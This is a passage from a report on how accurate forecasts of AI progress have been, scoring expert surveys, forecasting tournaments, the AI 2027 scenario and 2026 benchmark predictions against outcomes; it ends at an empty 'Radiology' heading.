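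Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. The research group AI Impacts found in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Several people, including Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but maintained that the experts still disagreed widely and that many past predictions had failed.

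Armstrong compared the groups again using better labels. Among AI researchers, 27% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists and 54% among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The groups may differ after all, though the numbers are small. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a closely related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews.

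Human-level AI had not arrived, so nobody's date could be right yet, and even an error-free spreadsheet could not have shown which group was more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop sound judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. They also thought it much harder to date an advance that needs a new insight than one that needs only more work. They noted that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove a major conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis of 1859.

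### The 2016 survey and its two framings

Researchers' forecasts can be checked sooner when they concern narrower tasks. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) answered, most of whom worked in universities. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid drawing more replies from people with strong views about AI's future.

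The survey included 32 narrow milestones, from winning at poker to folding laundry. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people forecast each one. A milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition separates capability from deployment, but it makes the forecasts hard to grade, because a laboratory may be able to do something it has never tried.

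The survey asked about each milestone in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions should have produced matching answers but often did not. Respondents who gave years thought a computer-written top-forty song had an even chance within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought 28 of the 32 milestones at least as likely as not within ten years under one version, but only 16 under the other.

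Wording made an even bigger difference to the forecasts for human-level AI. The survey asked most respondents when machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was an even chance within 45 years. It asked a smaller group about several occupations first, and then about when machines could do every occupation, and their answer was 122 years. Doing every task should include doing every job, so the second date should not be later than the first.

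In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay on the surveys, Alexander suggests that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. The respondents worked in machine learning, but often in a small part of it, such as computer vision. They also disagreed more than they realised. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74, yet more than half of all respondents guessed that their views did not differ much from the typical researcher's.

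### Levermore's scoring

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, using the answers from respondents who had given dates. He counted 10 milestones that had happened, while the researchers had expected about 9. He was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The researchers' Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.19. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Putting every milestone 1.5 times further away, or 1.5 times closer, would have raised the researchers' score to 0.26 or 0.27.

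After readers objected to some of the grades, Levermore changed two. He decided that AI had not beaten the very best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, but that it could explain its own moves in games. The total stayed at 10 and the score rose to 0.21. The score would have been 0.26 with the dates moved later and 0.29 with them moved earlier.

The researchers' score of 0.21 is about what someone would have got by giving every milestone a 31% chance, knowing only that 10 of the 32 would be met. That person would have had hindsight, but would not have known which milestones were easy. However, Levermore put the researchers at a disadvantage by rounding their probabilities down. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10% after five and a half years. Six milestones that he counted as 10% were met, and they account for about 70% of the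 total error.

The grades are also open to dispute. Levermore did not think AI could yet write a high-scoring school history essay, but Alexander, in the same year, thought it could. Alexander counted 11 milestones as met and found that the researchers' predictions were too early about as often as too late.

### The ten-year answers

The ten-year period for which respondents gave probabilities ended in May and June 2026. The table covers eight of the milestones, including all three that require a robot. The grades and the scores that follow are this report's own calculations.

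Alexander's essay is the source for the milestones on speech, factual questions and the school essay. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest in which the best human score was 90. The Associated Press reported in April 2026 that a two-legged robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor had run a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. At that pace it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run that distance.

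The other three are harder to grade. In November 2025 a song by an AI-generated act, Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. A few thousand sales can top that chart, so the ranking does not show that the song was good enough for the national top forty. The robot maker Figure showed a humanoid folding towels in August 2025, but the milestone requires folding as quickly and as well as a typical clothing-shop employee. No public demonstration appears to have met that standard, or to have shown a general-purpose robot that can build any Lego set from its instructions.

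| Milestone | Chance by 2026, from respondents giving probabilities | Chance by 2026, implied by respondents giving dates | Met by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | 50% | Yes, 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | 50% | Yes, 2022 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 25% | About 65% | Yes, 2023 |
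| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | Under 10% | Yes, 2025 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top forty | 27.5% | 50% | Disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | 90% | No |
| Assemble any Lego set | 57.5% | 50% | No |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 30% | 50% | Yes, judging by pace |

The respondents who gave probabilities score 0.38 on these eight milestones if the song counts as a failure and 0.44 if it counts as a success. Those who gave dates score about 0.38 either way, if the essay and Putnam figures are linearly interpolated from their answers. Both groups did worse than if they had given every milestone a 50% chance. However, eight chosen milestones are a poor sample, and the Putnam result alone adds more than 0.1 to either group's score.

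Counting all 32 milestones avoids selection bias. The ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 expected successes. Alexander had counted 11 by 2023, and the Putnam competition and the race bring the total to 13. Translation as good as an untrained bilingual person's and speech that passes for a voice actor's probably also belong on the list. On these figures, the researchers were roughly right or slightly too doubtful. But the answers from respondents who gave dates imply about 18 or 19 successes, which makes the same population of researchers look too hopeful.

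The researchers seem to have been too doubtful about language tasks and too hopeful about physical ones, although the evidence on physical tasks is thin. Nine of the milestones mainly involve reading or writing text or computer code. The researchers' probabilities imply about three successes among these nine, and their dates imply between four and five, but at least six happened. For the three robot milestones, the researchers expected between one and two successes, and there was one. They were too hopeful about folding and assembly, which require skilled hands, and too doubtful about running. Levermore noticed in 2023 that text and code were ahead of the forecasts while robotics and game playing were behind.

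Truck driving fits the same pattern. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people within ten years. The industry specialists in McKinsey's 2025 survey did not expect driverless trucks until 2032, though they were forecasting deployment rather than capability.

Whether the forecast for the game Angry Birds was right depends on the definition of "feasible". Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players by 2026, the highest figure for any milestone. It had not done so by 2023, and Levermore thought the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. The forecast was probably right if "feasible" means that a leading laboratory could do it within a year, but probably wrong if it means that someone has done it.

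### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and the forecasts were much less accurate. About 740 researchers answered, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived, all earlier than the new panel expected. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon.

AI had already reached some of these milestones before the survey. In 2019 the AI system Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so interpreted the question as describing a harder task.

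That excuse does not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had predicted were four, five, five, nine and ten years away. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so the right answer for all five was that they were already feasible.

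The researchers were also poor at ranking the tasks. The order in which they expected AI to master them had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The 2022 panel improved on some of the 2016 panel's forecasts. AI matched the best Putnam entrants in 2025, which the 2022 panel had expected in 2027 and the 2016 panel in 2051.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current date. The median change in predicted dates between 2016 and 2022 was three years. It would have been zero if researchers had held steady views about when each milestone would arrive, and six if they had repeated the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because "about six years" was a good answer for many language tasks in 2016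 but a bad one in 2022.

The next survey took place in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a much larger group of 2,778 researchers, who answered nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they expected many of the milestones substantially earlier than the 2022 panel had. The forecast date for human-level AI also moved from 2060 to 2047, after changing by only one year in the previous six.

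Researchers thus changed their minds abruptly once they could try the technology themselves. But much of the evidence had been available since 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model on which ChatGPT's technology was built. Most machine-learning researchers did not work on large language models, and in 2022 they seem to have known little more than attentive outsiders about how fast those models were improving.

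### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys define human-level AI differently, so their forecasts agree less than the dates alone suggest. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The later AI Impacts surveys required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A 2019 survey of 296 researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks.

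| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Show adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

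LEAP used the most detailed definition of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The familiar dates of 2039 for a 25% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance are conditional on that agreement.

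Removing that assumption lowers the probabilities. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% some time after 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

LEAP's date is later than the 2023 survey's, even though its definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach. The later date does not mean specialists became more doubtful, because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and they forecast when a product will be on sale and most of the panel will recognise it as AGI, while the 2023 respondents forecast only what would be feasible. Where the same LEAP experts answered a question twice, they became slightly less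 doubtful. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact on society by 2040, their average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field or to answer surveys about it, which would make the forecast dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of selection and framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

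Nobody can yet score these median dates, because the earliest of the recent ones is 2040. The few probabilities whose dates have passed provide very little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. The 2016 panel gave human-level AI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2025, and it was not. That outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 1% as under the panel's 10%, and only 1.8 times as likely under the panel's forecast as under one of 50%.

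An early arrival of AGI would be stronger evidence, but it would still be a single event. Suppose most LEAP panelists agree in 2035 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this less than a 20% chance, so the result would favour a rival who had said 80% by more than four to one. Critics could fairly say that the experts had been too doubtful on this question. Graders would also have to choose which survey question to score. If machines became able to do every job in 2080, the 2016 researchers would have been 19 years too early on their answer about tasks and 58 years too late on their answer about occupations.

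Accuracy on near-term questions does not show whose long-range forecasts are more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, and the second group's slight advantage could easily have been chance.

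## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Readers could dispute Levermore's grades for the 2016 milestones because the original questions were so open to interpretation. Organisers of forecasting tournaments try to prevent such disputes by publishing each question with its resolution criteria and a closing date. They score everyone on the same questions and reward accuracy with money or a place in a ranking. These rewards give entrants a reason to look up the current figures and report an honest probability, whereas people answering a survey lose nothing by naming the first date that comes to mind.

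### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most important tests were MATH, which contains mathematics contest problems compiled by Steinhardt's group, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

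| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. On the day the MATH question closed, a language model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. The forecasters' prediction of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier. But they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so the timing of Minerva's release explains only part of their error.

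Low pay might explain some of the error, since the average forecaster stood to earn about $80 per test for all four years. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed the score Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters, and suspected most machine-learning researchers had too, though nobody had recorded their forecasts.

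In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower on MATH and a 66% chance on MMLU, so neither result was a surprise. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt and came slightly closer overall. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above their range, even though they had an extra month and Steinhardt had publicly called their figure too low.

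Steinhardt graded himself on only two tests, but his success was probably not just luck. He had written down in advance where he expected the improvements to come from, and most of those sources contributed. The main thing he overlooked was that larger models usually train on more data as well.

Even these questions were open to interpretation. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, and Steinhardt's readers disagreed about whether the result counted. One pointed to a comment from early 2022 that ruled out calculators, but another found no such rule in the text of Metaculus's question.

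### Metaculus's record by type of question

Metaculus has done less well on AI overall than on those two tests. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from the site, with prizes for accurate forecasts. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

| Type of question | Example | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Best result on a language or image test | Too low |
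| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Too high |
| Research papers | New papers in one branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

Forecasters expected too little improvement on tests and too much growth in nearly everything else. These errors cancelled out when Open Philanthropy pooled all the questions, so an overall figure would have made the forecasters look unbiased. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually wrong by a wide margin, with more results falling in the bottom tenth of the forecast range than between there and the middle forecast.

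Open Philanthropy scored each forecast against an even spread of probability over all the allowed answers, which would score zero. Metaculus averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all its numerical questions, and about 30% of its AI forecasts did worse than the even spread. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, and those looking about two years ahead were no less accurate than those looking less than a year ahead.

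The analysis offers some evidence that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but it also lists reasons for caution. Supercomputers on the top-500 list mostly run scientific simulations, so their total power is a poor measure of AI. The number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so they measure little of the commercial growth that followed.

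### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity is the best direct comparison of specialists and superforecasters on AI. Its 169 participants worked through four stages between June and October. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

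Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred, with the Brier penalty for each probability in the last two columns. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Result that occurred | Specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
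|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | **0.58** | **0.82** |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, so their penalty is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. The superforecasters had given it 2.3%, so theirs is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. The penalties look similar because both are close to the maximum of 1, but the specialists had thought the event 3.7 times as likely. Both groups would have done much better on these four questions by answering 50% every time, for a penalty of 0.25.

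The four results are closely related, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Someone who underestimated those improvements in 2022 would have been wrong on all four questions for the same reason. The evidence in favour of the specialists is therefore probably nearer in strength to that from a single question, where the ratios between the two groups' probabilities range from about two to one to just under four to one. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour.

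Part of the specialists' advantage was knowing the latest results. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those answers were due, and Steinhardt suggests that the specialists may have heard about it sooner. One person who entered both this tournament and the Hypermind contest had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months before the public, and chose not to answer the question about it. Less scrupulous insiders could use such knowledge to win a contest without any skill at forecasting.

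Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

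Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the tournament gives no general reason to prefer the more optimistic group. Specialists also don't overestimate every green technology, since those surveyed about wind power in 2015 underestimated how fast its cost would fall. The AI questions measured capability while the climate questions mostly measured deployment, which may explain the tournament's opposite errors in the two fields. A laboratory needs only one good model to set a record on a test, but cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture require companies to finance and build many plants.

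### Why the groups tied and simple rules won

Across all 38 questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The groups tied partly because the specialists' advantage on AI and the superforecasters' advantage on climate technology offset each other. Many of the other questions concerned rare events that did not happen, and sensible forecasters get nearly the same score on these. A forecast of 1% for such an event has a Brier penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.0009 for a forecast of 3%. The two groups had also spent months reading each other's arguments, which may have brought their answers closer.

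Knowledge or forecasting skill still clearly helped. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But more of one seems to have made up for less of the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, and the typical participant beat neither. The institute attributes this to the fact that many of the quantities moved slowly and many of the possible events were unlikely, conditions in which both algorithms do well.

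Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. This suggests that individuals do worse than trend extrapolation because each has reasons to expect slightly more or less than the trend, and most of these adjustments add error. When many people's adjustments go in different directions, the median cancels them out and ends up close to the trend.

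Trend extrapolation fails when past data give no sign of what is coming. The best MATH score was 6.9% in August 2021 and about 7% just before Minerva, so extending that trend would have predicted almost no improvement in 2022. A gold medal at the Olympiad has no earlier values to extrapolate from. The algorithms' success over 38 mixed questions is therefore good evidence that forecasters should start from the trend, but weak evidence that doing so works for sudden advances in AI, which people most want to predict.

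### Accuracy and long-run risk

Participants who did well on the 38 short-run questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly. The correlations between accuracy and concern were close to zero for every risk, so the organisers could not use short-run accuracy, as they had hoped, to decide whose long-run views to trust.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and short-run events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) likewise considers excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Someone can predict AI systems' test scores well and still be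 wrong about whether people will keep control of much more capable systems.

The disagreement is also too large for a few test results to settle. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If a sceptic thinks an event is five times as likely in a future that ends in catastrophe as in one that does not, seeing it happen should raise the sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.6%. The participants looked together for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

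Some of the tournament's own questions about 2030 may be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The rule for resolving the question is clear, but the answer depends on Bostrom's judgement as well as on the technology.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and expected much faster progress. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people and ranked them by accuracy, much as a tournament would. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

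| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human specialists = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
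| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests. About two-thirds of them had some help, because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised two of the starting values. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%, which made a forecast of 40% much less bold.

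Among the tests, the forecasters' largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI found two reasons in their written explanations. Some had judged the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

A forecast that continued the trend would have been too low for revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. The same people expected public concern about technology to rise to about three times the level it reached. This mix of low and high forecasts differs from Metaculus's earlier record, in which forecasts of economic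 indicators had been slightly too high.

Entrants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as giving 50% for each. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the entrants had to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology.

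The survey cannot show how accurate AI specialists in general are, because the AI Digest found most of its entrants through its newsletter and the social network X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, most of them five years or less, and half of all entrants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who follow AI closely enough to enter probably knew the tests better than a typical researcher did. Nobody put these questions to a random sample of specialists, who might have done worse, as the respondents to the 2022 survey of researchers did.

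### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI taking over computer programming and then advancing to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within 2027. Three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The scenario contains enough figures for its writers to grade its predictions for the first year.

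The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with the scenario's pace, and concludes that progress ran at about 65% of that pace. At that rate, changes that the scenario placed six months apart would take a little over nine months. The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew nearly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project grouped the predictions by subject first and chose the lower figure, which made its forecast look less accurate.

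The forecasters' clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. The forecasters also thought they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

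Their forecast for the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has two grades. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes a human professional and finds the length at which a system succeeds a given share of the time. Progress at the 80% success level was 1.04 times as fast as in the project's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on its published graph. The graph contained an error, and most readers saw only the graph.

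The 65% figure is for 2025 and may already be out of date. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research, though before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

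The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. In that scenario, AI was speeding up research on AI software by 1.9 times at the end of 2026, a similar number. But METR measured how quickly one company's models improved on well-defined tasks, which is a different quantity and may exaggerate real progress. Still, some well-informed people had expected much less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

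In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Both readings could be right, because Anthropic's models may have improved quickly on tidy tasks while OpenAI's struggled with messy ones. The most important events in *AI 2027* are due in 2027, so neither reading can confirm or refute the scenario yet.

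### Questions about 2026

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included a question about AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Outside mathematics, two of LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be at least partly judged, because they concern records, which can only go up.

In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore too low, and AI reached the 2030 figure almost five years early. However, the score is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and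 together had solved three different ones, so the jump in what AI could do was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

The other forecast was for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median and was less than half an hour short of the other two. Companies have released stronger models since May, so those two medians will probably also prove too low by the time the question closes on 31 December.

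Grading such forecasts is becoming harder because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated could complete 12-hour tasks with 50% success, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Forecasts of 8 hours and 40 hours would both be consistent with that measurement. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that 50% success is a low standard for practical work and that the measure covers only software.

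Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about other kinds of task. She gave five about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. By her August assessment, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had thought likely. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought unlikely. Whether it could plan a child's birthday party remained uncertain, since no one had documented AI doing so from start to finish.

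Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but this does not mean her probabilities were badly wrong. She gave five milestones an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies five successes by the end of the year. By mid-August about four had happened, counting two that she considered probable or met in spirit. She also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

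LEAP's panel also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters expected less of AI than specialists did. However, LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so their backgrounds differ from those of the 2022 specialists.

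Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the record doubled between April and May alone. All three dates now look late, but they are among the longest-range forecasts on this measure that anyone will soon be able to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that leading AI tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release. This makes it hard for organisers to ask about the same test a decade ahead. Nearly all of these tournaments' results therefore cover periods of three years or less, and they do not show whether the same forecasters would be too doubtful, too hopeful or well calibrated over ten.

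## Claims by AI leaders that specialists doubted: radiology, programming and mathematics

Forecasts that reach the public usually come from interviews and conference stages, where speakers give a date and few details, unlike the carefully worded questions used in tournaments. Three such forecasts, whose dates have now passed, drew public doubts. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, spoke about radiologists in 2016. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke about a famous mathematics problem in January 2025, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke about programming in March 2025.

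### Radiology

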